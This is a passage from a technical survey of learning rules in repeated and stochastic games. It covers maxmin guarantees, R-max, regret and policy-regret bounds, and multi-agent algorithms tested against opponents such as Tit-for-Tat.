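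In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the option's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward.

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The total of the rewards minus the promises in these tests must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

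An agent can meet both demands by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero.

1. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or the balance of its account if that is lower.
3. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that overestimates the payoff loses money whenever its bid wins, until it can no longer afford high bids. The allowance makes exploration possible. Each hypothesis must receive an infinite amount over time so that it can always be tested again, but the average amount paid out per round must tend to zero. Accounts never become negative, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance.

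In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has overestimated by at most about 16 points in total, or 0.0016 per round. But the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough for a bid of 1/2. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the conditions and cuts this to about 660 rounds, but it raises the bound on the overestimate after 10,000 rounds to about 0.033 per round.

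The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different action and promise a payoff of 1, and the agent would never test it.

### Why two such agents may cooperate, and why the floor is the pure maxmin payoff

In a repeated game, one hypothesis recommends the maxmin action in every round and estimates its reward as the pure maxmin payoff. The action never earns less than that, so no series of tests can count against the hypothesis, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's own estimate is therefore at least the pure maxmin payoff. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the lower limit of its average reward is also at least the pure maxmin payoff. This result is one half of the folk theorem that Oesterheld and colleagues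 prove for two such agents, but it holds against any opponent.

The other half concerns mixtures of joint actions that give both players more than their pure maxmin payoffs. For any such mixture, there are two agents that meet both demands and play the joint actions with frequencies as close to the mixture as desired.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose both players earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. The pure maxmin payoff is 0.2, from defecting. Both agents always estimate a payoff of 0.5. In 90% of rounds, they cooperate and test nothing. In the rest, one agent tries an action while the other defects, which is the most damaging reply. The first agent uses these rounds to test every hypothesis that recommends the action and promises more than 0.5. Defecting earns only 0.2 in these tests, so each hypothesis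 that recommends it falls short of its promise by at least 0.3 per test. The agents average at least 0.54, which is more than they estimate, and they meet both demands.

Rules that minimise regret end up defecting in this game, whereas the two agents cooperate. They do so only because their designer has coordinated the tests with the punishments, so the theorem shows that such agents can cooperate but not that every pair will.

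In matching pennies, the same theorem allows an outcome in which the coins match in only 10% of rounds. The learner then earns 0.1 per round, well below v = 1/2 but above its pure maxmin payoff of 0. The theory allows this because it has to apply even when the environment predicts the learner perfectly. An opponent who foresees every move can hold the learner to 0, so no higher payoff can be guaranteed.

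This changes if the agent can also choose the option "toss a coin and show the result" and the opponent can't predict the toss. This option yields 1/2 on average against every opponent. If a hypothesis recommends it and promises slightly less than 1/2, the hypothesis gains on average in tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must earn at least 1/2 in the long run. By the same reasoning, an agent whose options include a maxmin strategy must earn at least v in the long run in any game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove general results of this kind for options with independent random payoffs, and for nonrandom payoffs that the agent lacks the computing power to predict.

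They still do not require rational agents to randomise, partly because some agents may be unable to do it unpredictably. They also object to using regret as a standard when the environment responds to the agent's probabilities. In their example, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. Always taking option 2 earns 1/4 per round with no regret, while always taking option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4.

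### The conditions behind the guarantees

Four conditions account for most of the differences between these rules: whether the learner keeps trying every action, whether the loss from exploration becomes small, whether estimates rest on enough data, and whether choices are unpredictable in games where v exceeds the pure maxmin payoff. Only the last is necessary to reach v in such games. Payoff assessments reach the pure maxmin payoff without the first and third, because high initial assessments ensure that the learner gives up on an action only after it yields less than expected. That works when the learner makes one decision per round. In a game tree, the learner's own later exploration can lower the payoff from a good first move, and Jehiel and Samet's example shows that it then needs averages over many rounds.

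| Rule | Keeps trying every action | Exploration becomes cheap | Enough data | Unpredictable | Secured when players move at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erev and Roth | Yes, but too rarely | Yes | No | Not always | Neither v nor the pure maxmin payoff |
| Payoff assessments | No | Yes | No | No | Pure maxmin payoff, after a high start |
| S-algorithm | No | Not always | No | Not always | Neither |
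| SALT | Yes, through trembles | Yes | Yes | Not always | Pure maxmin payoff minus ε |
| Bidding hypotheses | Tests those that keep promising more | Yes | Yes | Only with a source of randomness | Pure maxmin payoff, or v with randomness |
| Exploring and averaging | Yes | If δ is small | Yes | No | Pure maxmin payoff minus ε |
| Exp3 with slowly falling exploration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | v |

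## 1997 to 2026: unknown games whose state changes with play

In a repeated game, the players face the same choices and payoffs in every round. In many situations, though, their actions also affect the choices and payoffs in later rounds. A firm that loses a price war, for example, has less money for the next one. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced a model for such situations, the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has finitely many states, each with its own stage game. In every round, the players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions together determine the learner's payoff and the probability of each next state. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

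### The maxmin value and the problem of traps

The maxmin value of a stochastic game is the highest long-run average payoff that the learner can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, against every opponent. It can depend on the starting state. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that an opponent can also limit the learner to about this value, as in the minimax theorem.

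If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, a player who knows the game can find its value by working backwards from the last round. Suppose the first of two rounds is matching pennies, where the learner gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If both players show heads, the second round is matching pennies again, and otherwise it pays 0. The second round of matching pennies is worth 0.5, so matching on heads in the first round is worth 1.5 in total, matching on tails 1, and a mismatch 0. The learner can secure an expected total of 0.6 by showing heads with probability 0.4. An even mix, which is optimal for the first round alone, would secure only 0.5.

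When the state changes with play, a learner who doesn't know the game may be unable to undo an exploratory move. Suppose the learner must choose between two doors, one leading to a payoff of 1 in every round forever and the other to a payoff of 0 in every round forever. A player who knows which door is which has a maxmin value of 1. Any learning rule picks the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two possible arrangements, so it can't guarantee an expected average payoff above 1/2. The learner sees a mistake immediately but can't reverse it. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that an opponent can also create such a trap by locking the learner in a bad state before it knows how to avoid that state.

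No rule can therefore guarantee the value in every unknown stochastic game. The positive results assume there are no permanent traps or use a lower benchmark. Some give the learner a reset action that returns it to the start, or divide play into episodes that each start over. Jehiel and Samet's game trees also restart after every round. Other results assume that the learner can always return to any state.

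### What the learner sees

Monderer and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, studied a player who has no prior beliefs about its payoffs or about Nature's behaviour. They distinguished perfect monitoring, in which the player sees Nature's move after each round, from imperfect monitoring, in which it sees only its own payoff. Perfect monitoring gives less than full feedback, because a player who doesn't know the payoff table can't tell what payoffs its other actions would have given. They call Nature's moves "states", but the player doesn't see them before choosing, so this is a repeated game against Nature, not a stochastic game with several states.

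A player who sees only their own payoffs can get at least the pure maxmin payoff in all but at most n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of actions, however long the game lasts. The player tries each action once and then always picks the one with the highest worst payoff so far. Each action can yield less than the pure maxmin payoff at most once, because its worst payoff is then lower than the maxmin action's. In the three-action game in which an opponent could manipulate the S-algorithm's aspiration, this rule yields less than 2 in at most two rounds.

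What the player sees matters for another benchmark, the competitive ratio. An action's competitive ratio is the largest ratio, over Nature's moves, of the best action's payoff to its own. Suppose action 1 pays 42, 10 or 2, depending on Nature's move. Action 2 pays 21, 5 or 1 in one game, and 5, 1 or 21 in another. Action 1 has the lower ratio in the first game (1 against 2), and action 2 in the second (10 against 10.5). If Nature makes its three moves equally often, a player who sees only its own payoffs can't tell which game it is in. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that no rule can achieve the best ratio in nearly all rounds of every game under imperfect monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, a randomising rule can do so with high probability, after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy.

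### R-max: earn well or learn

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extended the guarantee to mixed strategies and to games with many states. Its learner observes the state, the payoffs and, after each round, the opponent's move. It is also given the highest possible payoff, Rmax. It keeps a model of the game with an entry for every combination of a state, one of its own actions and an opposing action.

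1. At first, every entry is unknown. In the model, an unknown entry pays Rmax and leads to an imaginary state that pays Rmax forever.
2. The learner computes the policy with the highest guaranteed average payoff over the next T rounds of the model. It follows this policy for T rounds or until it has learned a new entry.
3. Once it has visited an entry often enough, it marks the entry as known and replaces the optimistic assumptions with the observed payoff and the observed frequencies of the next states.

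The number T must be large enough that a good policy comes within ε of its long-run guarantee in T rounds. If the learner doesn't know T, it can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and later rounds make up for the early losses.

Since the model is deliberately too optimistic, why doesn't the opponent exploit it? Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the known entries are exact. Let v_T be the highest average payoff that a player who knows the game can guarantee over T rounds. The model never pays less than the real game, so the learner's policy guarantees at least v_T in the model. In the real game, the results can differ only if play reaches an unknown entry. If this happens within the T rounds with probability q, then

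expected average payoff ≥ v_T − q

If q is below 0.05, the learner earns within 0.05 of v_T. Otherwise, it has at least a 5% chance of visiting an unknown entry. If the opponent keeps the learner away from unknown entries, play stays in the part of the game that the model describes correctly, and the learner earns what it expects. The opponent can force low payoffs only by letting the learner gather information about unknown entries, and there is a limited amount to learn. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this the "implicit explore or exploit" property, because the learner doesn't know in advance which it will do.

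They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within 2ε of the best guarantee of any policy that settles within T rounds. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The theorem avoids the problem of traps by measuring each policy's guarantee from its worst starting state. In the example with the two doors, this benchmark is 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The theorem is mainly useful in games where players can get from any state to any other.

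With a single state and fixed payoffs, one visit is enough to learn an entry. In matching pennies, the model overestimates only the payoffs of the two mismatches, and the learner corrects each after seeing it once, so its expected total is at least T/2 − 2 for every T. With several states, the learner also has to estimate the probabilities of the next states, which in theory requires many more visits. For ten states, two actions per player, T = 10 and ε = 0.1, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula requires about 64 billion visits to each entry. They doubt that polynomial time is a useful practical guarantee, since realistic problems tend to have very many states and large values of T.

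### Inferring hidden moves from payoff counts

A learner using R-max must see the opponent's moves to know which entry to update. Kuminov and Tennenholtz removed this requirement for a class of games that they call generic. In these games, for each state and each action by the learner, different opposing actions lead to different payoffs. Matching pennies is generic, but the L-or-R game is not, because L gives a payoff of 1 against three of the four opposing combinations. Kuminov and Tennenholtz also assume that the actions determine the next state without randomness, and that the learner has a reset action, which gives a payoff of 0.

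Even in a generic game, the learner can't immediately tell which payoffs result from the same opposing action. Suppose action A yields 1 or 4 and action B yields 2 or 3. The opposing action that makes A yield 1 might make B yield either 2 or 3. The maxmin payoff is 2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, where the learner guarantees it by playing A with probability 1/4.

The learner finds out by sampling. In a small share of the T-round sequences, it picks one round at random, plays a random action there, records the payoff and resets. The opponent can't predict these samples, so the counts for A and B both reflect how often the opponent used each of its actions. If A yields 1 in about 70% of its samples and B yields 3 in about 70%, the same opposing action must have produced both payoffs.

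This fails if the opponent uses both actions equally often, but then the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. It treats them as a single action that pays the average, 2.5 for both A and B. The learner then gets this payoff on average, and it is at least the maxmin payoff in either case. To exploit the learner's ignorance, the opponent has to favour one action, and the learner can detect this from the counts.

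The learner separates two groups of payoffs when their counts differ by more than a multiple of l^(3/4), where l is the number of times the opponent has used an action from the combined group in that state since the last update. Random variation in the counts is of order √l, so with high probability the learner never matches payoffs incorrectly. But l^(3/4) shrinks as a share of l, from 10% when l is 10,000 to 1% when l is 100 million. An opponent who avoids a split for long must therefore use the actions in a group almost equally often.

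The number of groups to split and payoffs to discover is limited, so Kuminov and Tennenholtz conclude that, after a polynomial number of rounds, the expected average payoff is at least 1 − ε times the benchmark with probability at least 1 − δ. The benchmark is the best guarantee available to a player who knows the game and also resets after every T rounds. They had considered applying the bandit algorithm of Auer and colleagues to whole policies, but every version they tried needed time exponential in the number of states.

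### How far the learner falls short

Later papers measure the shortfall, which is T times the maxmin value minus the learner's total payoff. They usually call it regret, although the benchmark is the value of the game, not the best action in hindsight.

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) considers a single long game without resets in which the learner sees the opponent's moves. The learner keeps a range of plausible probabilities for each possible next state. It picks the most favourable game within these ranges and plays a maxmin policy for that game. It updates the policy whenever its number of observations for some entry has doubled. Like R-max, it is optimistic, but its optimism declines gradually with each observation.

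If play reaches every state within D rounds on average, whatever the two players do, the shortfall is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Under the weaker assumption that the learner has some way to reach any state within D rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, the shortfall is of order T^(2/3). Wei and colleagues prove the second bound by dividing the game into blocks of H rounds. A block's starting state can increase the shortfall by up to about D, which totals about DT/H over all blocks, and errors in the estimated probabilities add an amount of order √(HT). Longer blocks reduce the first amount and increase the second, and the best H is of order T^(1/3). Wei and colleagues left open whether better bounds are possible.

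They calculate that, for fixed numbers of states and actions, R-max needs on the order of D³/ε⁶ rounds to come within ε of the value, while their rule needs on the order of D/ε³. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, R-max needs about 100,000 times as many rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A Bayesian learner can use random draws instead of optimism. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), the learner draws a game from its current beliefs before each episode and plays an equilibrium strategy for that game. In the drawn game, this strategy guarantees at least the game's value, whatever the opponent does. Averaged over the beliefs, the drawn game has the same value as the true one. The expected shortfall is therefore at most the expected difference between what the same play would earn in the drawn game and in the true one, which depends on how well the learner knows the game.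 This bound holds against any opponent, but only on average over the prior, so it isn't a guarantee in Megiddo's non-Bayesian sense.

### Unseen moves in episodic games

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner who sees only the states and its own payoffs. The game consists of K episodes of H rounds each, so no state can trap the learner beyond the end of an episode. Because the learner doesn't see the opponent's moves, it can't work out how they affect the next state, even from unlimited data, but it can secure the value without knowing this.

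Their algorithm runs a separate bandit rule, similar to Exp3-IX, for each state and round of the episode. Each rule uses the immediate payoff plus an estimate of what the learner can still earn from the next state. The estimates start at the highest possible total and include a bonus for states the learner has rarely visited, which encourages it to explore them. Recent results count more than old ones because the opponent may have changed its behaviour.

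The total shortfall over K episodes is at most of order K^(2/3), and this bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. This matters with several opponents, because five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint moves. The earlier bounds that Tian and colleagues cite grew with this number, even for learners who could see the moves. The same paper also gives a bound of order √K for a learner who sees the opposing moves, but it depends on the number of those moves.

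### Why the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

In a repeated game, a learner can match the best single action in hindsight about as quickly as it can secure v. Brafman and Tennenholtz asked in 2002 whether a polynomial-time rule could be universally consistent in stochastic games. Tian and colleagues show that universal consistency can take exponentially many episodes if the opponent's moves are hidden.

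Their example works like a combination lock. In each of the H rounds of an episode, the learner chooses between two actions. A secret string of H bits, the same in every episode, determines the right choices, and the learner gets a high payoff at the end only if it makes all of them. The opponent also draws a new random string in each episode, which scrambles the states the learner passes through. The learner therefore can't infer anything about the secret string from the states and must rely on the final payoff alone, as in a bandit problem with 2^H actions. Over K episodes, its regret against the best policy is at least on the order of the smaller of √(2^H × K) and K. With H = 30, the learner needs on the order of a billion episodes before its average regret can start to fall.

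The value of this game is easy to secure because it is low. A hostile opponent could pick a new secret string at random in every episode, and then any policy would open the lock with probability only 1/2^H. The best policy in hindsight does well only because the opponent happened to keep the string fixed, and the learner has no quick way to discover this.

Tian and colleagues cite a result by Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu that competing with the best policy is computationally hard even when the learner sees the opponent's moves. *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) therefore also uses the value as its benchmark, which requires the learner to find a good defence but not to exploit a weak opponent.

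### The best rates in 2026

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduces a benchmark between these two. It is the value the game would have if, in each state, the opponent could use only the mixed strategies it used there in some episode. The benchmark is never below the ordinary value, and it equals the payoff of the best reply against an opponent that never changes its policy. In matching pennies, for example, the benchmark is 1 against an opponent that always shows heads, but it drops to 1/2 if that opponent shows tails in even one of a million episodes. The paper gives an algorithm whose shortfall from this benchmark is of order √K if the opponent's policy never changes and of order K^(2/3) in the worst case.

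*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why algorithms with a separate bandit rule for each state have trouble doing better. Suppose a later state gives the learner a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 per episode for 10,000 more. The state's average loss is only 0.01 at the end. Over those last 10,000 episodes, the rule for the earlier round registers a total loss of less than 100 instead of 10,000, so it does little to avoid the state. Forgetting old results faster would help here, but would leave less data for telling similar actions apart. If the learner effectively uses only the last W of K episodes, slow adaptation adds about W to its regret and noisy estimates add about K/√W. The best compromise is W = K^(2/3), which makes both terms of order K^(2/3). Liu and colleagues prove that the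 algorithm from the earlier 2026 paper can't achieve lower-order regret than this with a fixed learning rate.

Their own algorithm keeps a long list of candidate tables, each predicting the learner's remaining loss from every state. It learns a separate policy for each table and weights the tables by how well they do over whole episodes. In each state, it mixes these policies. If it always followed the table with the lowest prediction for the current state, no prediction would be higher than the one it relied on in the previous round, and the feedback would never understate the true loss. But that table might have a tiny weight, which would make the estimates very noisy. The algorithm therefore solves an optimisation problem in every episode to balance the two errors, allowing for any influence the opponent might have on the next state.

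The bound on the shortfall is of order H^(3/2) × S × √(AK), apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the total number of states and A is the number of the learner's actions. It holds with high probability against opponents who react to earlier episodes, and it also holds for the stronger benchmark. This is the first worst-case bound of order √K when the opponent's moves are unseen. No rule can improve on √K, because the same lower limit applies even without an opponent. Over a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced both the algorithm and the proofs.

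The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. With ten states, five rounds per episode and 10,000 episodes, the list can contain up to about 10^47 tables. Tian and colleagues' algorithm needs only modest computation, but its bound is of order K^(2/3). Liu and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach √K.

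## 2003 to 2026: opponents who react, and whether the maxmin payoff is enough

A safe rule gets at least v against every opponent, but some opponents would give a learner far more if it cooperated with them. A learner can have low regret and never discover this, as can happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Tit-for-Tat

Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, use these payoffs for the learner:

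| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns at least 1 and cooperating may earn 0, so the maxmin payoff v is 1. Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner who always defects earns 5 once and 1 from then on, for a total of 1,004, while one who always cooperates earns 3,000.

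Regret ranks the two in the opposite order. The defector faced one cooperation and 999 defections. Cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3, so the defector has no regret. The cooperator faced 1,000 cooperations, against which defecting would have earned 5,000, so its regret is 2,000. But regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, and here they depend on the learner's. Always defecting could not have earned 5,000, because Tit-for-Tat would have stopped cooperating after the first round.

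A universally consistent learner must therefore defect in nearly every round. Each time it cooperates, it earns at least 1 less than it would have by defecting against the same move. With exponential weights, the regret bound for 10,000 rounds of this game is about 294, so the learner cooperates at most about 294 times on average. Tit-for-Tat cooperates at most once more than the learner does, which limits the learner's expected total to about 11,200, compared with 30,000 for constant cooperation. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, trace the problem to the standard's origin in the study of large populations, where one player's moves hardly affect how the others play later.

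The guarantee of v still makes sense when opponents react, because it compares the payoffs the learner received with a number that depends only on the payoff table. Vanishing regret still proves that a learner gets v, even when the best action in hindsight would not have earned the payoff used to calculate regret.

### Policy regret

Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a measure in 2012 that takes reactions into account. Let f_t be the function that gives the opponents' move in round t from the learner's earlier actions. Policy regret after T rounds is

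max over a of ( u(a, f_1) + u(a, f_2(a)) + … + u(a, f_T(a, …, a)) ) − (total payoff received)

The first part is what the learner would have earned by playing a from the start, with the opponents reacting to a. Against Tit-for-Tat, the constant defector has a policy regret of 3,000 − 1,004 = 1,996, and the constant cooperator has none.

No rule can keep average policy regret low against every reactive opponent. Powers and colleagues give an example with two possible opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. The other cooperates until the learner first cooperates and then defects forever. Always cooperating earns 3 per round against grim trigger, and always defecting earns 5 per round against the other, but whichever move the learner makes first, one of the two opponents would respond by defecting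 forever.

If the learner cooperates in round 1 with probability p, its average policy regret in a long game is at least about 2(1 − p) against grim trigger and 4p against the other opponent. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/3, where both are 4/3. Every rule therefore has a policy regret of at least about 4T/3 over T rounds against one of the two. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved a general lower bound on policy regret that is proportional to T. The learner can still get v = 1 against both opponents by defecting.

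The learner can do better if its opponents remember only its last m actions. It can then divide the game into blocks, repeat one action throughout each block, and treat each block as a single round of a bandit problem. In a block of 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, cooperating averages at least 2.97 and defecting at most 1.04, so the learner finds that cooperating gives the higher payoff. Using blocks of length L adds about √(TL) to policy regret because the learner learns more slowly, and about mT/L because opponents still remember the previous block at the start of each new one. For fixed m, the best L is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Dekel, Jian Ding, Tomer Koren and Yuval Peres proved in 2014 that this order is the best possible under own-payoff feedback.

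But a learner that repeats an action throughout a block can lose the guarantee of v. In matching pennies, an opponent who sees the first coin of a block can win all the other rounds in it, so with blocks of 100 rounds the learner may average no more than 0.01 per round.

### Testing experts for longer and longer

*How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) avoids this by having the learner choose among strategies for the repeated game, called experts. "Always cooperate", Tit-for-Tat and "draw from this mixed strategy in every round" can all be experts. The learner works in phases.

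1. Usually pick the expert with the highest average payoff so far, but with a small, falling probability pick one at random.
2. Follow that expert for one round more than the last time.
3. Add the payoffs from this phase to the expert's average.

The opponent gets time to respond to each expert. Against Tit-for-Tat, a phase of n rounds of cooperation yields an average payoff of at least 3 − 3/n, and a phase of n rounds of defection yields at most 1 + 4/n. Defecting can look much better when n is 1, but cooperating always yields more from n = 4 on. Each phase also becomes a small share of the game, like Baños's intervals. An expert's hundredth phase makes up about 2% of the rounds in which the learner has followed that expert.

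The experts can include a maxmin strategy that draws a new action independently in every round, as a safety net that works for the same reason as in the simplified version of Baños's scheme. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), a sequel by de Farias and Megiddo, analyses several schedules for trying experts, including exploring only at the start and exploring at a constant rate.

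To match the best expert, the learner needs an opponent whose response settles quickly enough. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, call such an opponent flexible. Against it, each expert must have a fixed long-run payoff μ, and the expert's average payoff over s rounds must come within c/s^r of μ in expectation, for some constants c and r > 1/4, whatever happened before. Unlike grim trigger, Tit-for-Tat is flexible, because its play depends only on the learner's last move.

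A partner who uses fictitious play isn't flexible either, even though it never punishes the learner for past actions. Suppose both players want to choose the same action, and the learner has played action 1 for 10,000 rounds. The partner will switch to action 2 only after the learner has played action 2 for about 10,000 rounds. But when the learner has followed an expert for 10,000 rounds in total, that expert's phases are still only about 141 rounds long, so a phase of action 2 would end long before the partner switched.

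### No rule can wait long enough

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that a better schedule could not solve this, even if the learner knows the payoffs and no mistake permanently lowers its average payoff. They call an opponent open-ended if sticking to an expert forever yields the same long-run average payoff from any point in the game. This excludes grim trigger but doesn't limit how long the opponent takes to respond.

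Their proof uses a coordination game with N actions, in which the learner earns 1 if the players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each expert is a single action. If N is 10, then v = 1/10.

Against a learner that eventually settles on one action, the opponent plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, whenever the learner plays the action it was least likely to settle on, the opponent plays that same action in the next round. Otherwise, the opponent continues at random. Sticking to that action would earn the learner 1 per round, but it has probably settled on another action, which earns 1/10, so its average falls short of 1 by at least about 0.8.

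If the learner never settles on an action, the opponent estimates how long the learner is likely to keep its current one, plays at random for that long, and then starts to match. Sticking to any action would earn the learner 1 per round in the long run, but it nearly always switches before the matching starts. The opponent makes each wait long enough that the learner's chances of outlasting them sum to at most δ over the whole game. The learner's average therefore falls short of 1 by at least 0.9 − δ, which leaves it with little more than v.

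Some rules settle with one probability and keep exploring with another. Combining the two attacks shows that for every rule there is an open-ended opponent against whom the shortfall is at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

This is about 0.32 for ten actions and approaches 1/2 as N grows. For rules that may or may not settle, the opponent might have to do something no program can do, because whether the learner will ever move on may be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore leave open whether some program could match the best expert against every open-ended opponent that is itself a program. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only when doing so makes sense given the partners' beliefs about the learner.

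### A target class, with safety against everyone else

Three years after R-max, Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave up on doing well against every reactive opponent and let the designer choose a target class instead. After a polynomial number of rounds, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must come within ε of three standards:

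- against a member of the target class, the payoff of the best reply to that opponent (targeted optimality);
- against a copy of itself, the payoff of a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players (compatibility);
- against anyone else, v (safety).

The MetaStrategy algorithm targets stationary opponents, who draw their moves from the same mixed strategy in every round. Its inputs are both players' payoffs and all the moves played so far.

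1. It opens with a "bully" strategy, the mixed strategy that would earn it the most if the opponent gave the best one-round reply. If this pays badly, it may switch to a best reply during the test period.
2. It compares the frequencies of the opponent's moves at the beginning and end of the test period. If they are close, it treats the opponent as stationary and plays a best reply to them.
3. If they differ, it keeps bullying if that has worked, and otherwise replies to the opponent's recent moves.
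4. For the rest of the game, it monitors its average payoff. Whenever the average falls too far below v, it plays a maxmin strategy for a while.

The fallback works because a maxmin strategy pulls the average payoff back towards v, but this can take a long time. If a learner in matching pennies has averaged 0.4 over 1,000 rounds, it needs about 4,000 rounds of playing heads and tails with equal probability to raise that average to 0.48.

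In a tournament on games from GAMUT, a large collection of game generators, MetaStrategy earned the highest average payoff over the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds against every type of opponent except itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, its bully strategy is to defect. Tit-for-Tat responds by defecting in every round after the first, so it looks like a stationary opponent, and MetaStrategy defects forever.

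Powers and colleagues therefore extended the target class to opponents whose moves depend on the last k rounds. Their algorithm PCM(A) records how the opponent behaves after every possible history of length k and computes a best reply to the whole pattern. The algorithm needs many observations of each history, and a Prisoner's Dilemma has 4 histories of length 1 and more than a million of length 10.

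An algorithm can also gain a lot by playing well against copies of itself. PCM(S), a related algorithm for stationary opponents, uses a signal to recognise other copies and then coordinates with them on an efficient outcome. With payoffs between −1 and 1, two copies averaged 0.496 across the test games, compared with 0.118 for two players using smoothed fictitious play and 0.103 for two maxmin players.

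#### Three alternatives

*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) makes it easier to learn against opponents with long memories. Its algorithm, CMLeS, first checks whether the other players are also running CMLeS. If they are, all play a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, it builds a model of the opponent for each memory length from 0 up to a chosen limit, and selects the model with the shortest memory whose predictions agree with those of the longer-memory models. It then applies R-max, treating recent histories as states.

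In a Prisoner's Dilemma with three players, the upper limit on the opponents' memory was set at 10 rounds, but they remembered only five. They defected if CMLeS had defected in any of those five rounds. CMLeS identified the memory length in about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by round 16,000. PCM(A) kept exploring at random, because there are about a billion possible 10-round histories.

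The published version of CMLeS was not safe, because it could settle on a model that didn't fit the opponent and keep earning less than v. Chakraborty and Stone's corrected version regularly checks the average payoff, then plays the maxmin strategy long enough to make up any deficit.

*Efficient No-regret Multiagent Learning* (Banerjee and Peng, 2005) presents NoRA, a method that needs much less information because the learner has to see only its own payoffs. NoRA adds constant exploration and Exp3's payoff estimates to any of a large class of rules with regret of order √T. It comes close to the best reply against stationary opponents and close to v against all others. With five players and ten actions each, the required number of rounds depends on 10 × ln 10, or about 23, whereas MetaStrategy's bound depends on the 100,000 joint actions. However, constant exploration limits NoRA's accuracy.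 If the learner explores in 1% of rounds and payoffs go up to 5, the safety theorem covers only margins above 0.15. Banerjee and Peng ran no experiments. Because NoRA builds on rules with low regret, it also ends up defecting against Tit-for-Tat, except when it explores.

Crandall and Goodrich designed M-Qubed to cooperate where possible. It estimates the future payoff of each action after each combination of last moves, counting a payoff in the next round at 95% of its value now. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning v = 1 forever is worth 20, and mutual cooperation is worth 60. All estimates start at 100, the value of earning 5 forever, so the learner tries every action before it settles for a lower payoff.

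M-Qubed switches between two rules for choosing an action. The bold rule plays the action with the highest estimated value if that exceeds the value of receiving the maxmin payoff v in every round, and a maxmin strategy otherwise. The cautious rule plays a maxmin strategy whenever the average payoff so far is no higher than v. If the bold rule earns less than v, M-Qubed becomes more likely to use the cautious one. Crandall and Goodrich prove that this secures v in the long run. In experiments, two copies learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned 3 each, but M-Qubed often failed to cooperate with other kinds of learners.

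| Rule | What the learner needs | What it can get beyond v | Long-run average against Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Farias and Megiddo's experts | Its own payoffs and a list of experts | The payoff of the best expert, if the opponent is flexible | 3, if an expert cooperates |
| MetaStrategy | Both players' payoffs and all moves | Nearly the best reply to stationary opponents | 1 |
| PCM(A) | All players' payoffs and all moves | Nearly the best reply to opponents with memory k | Nearly 3 |
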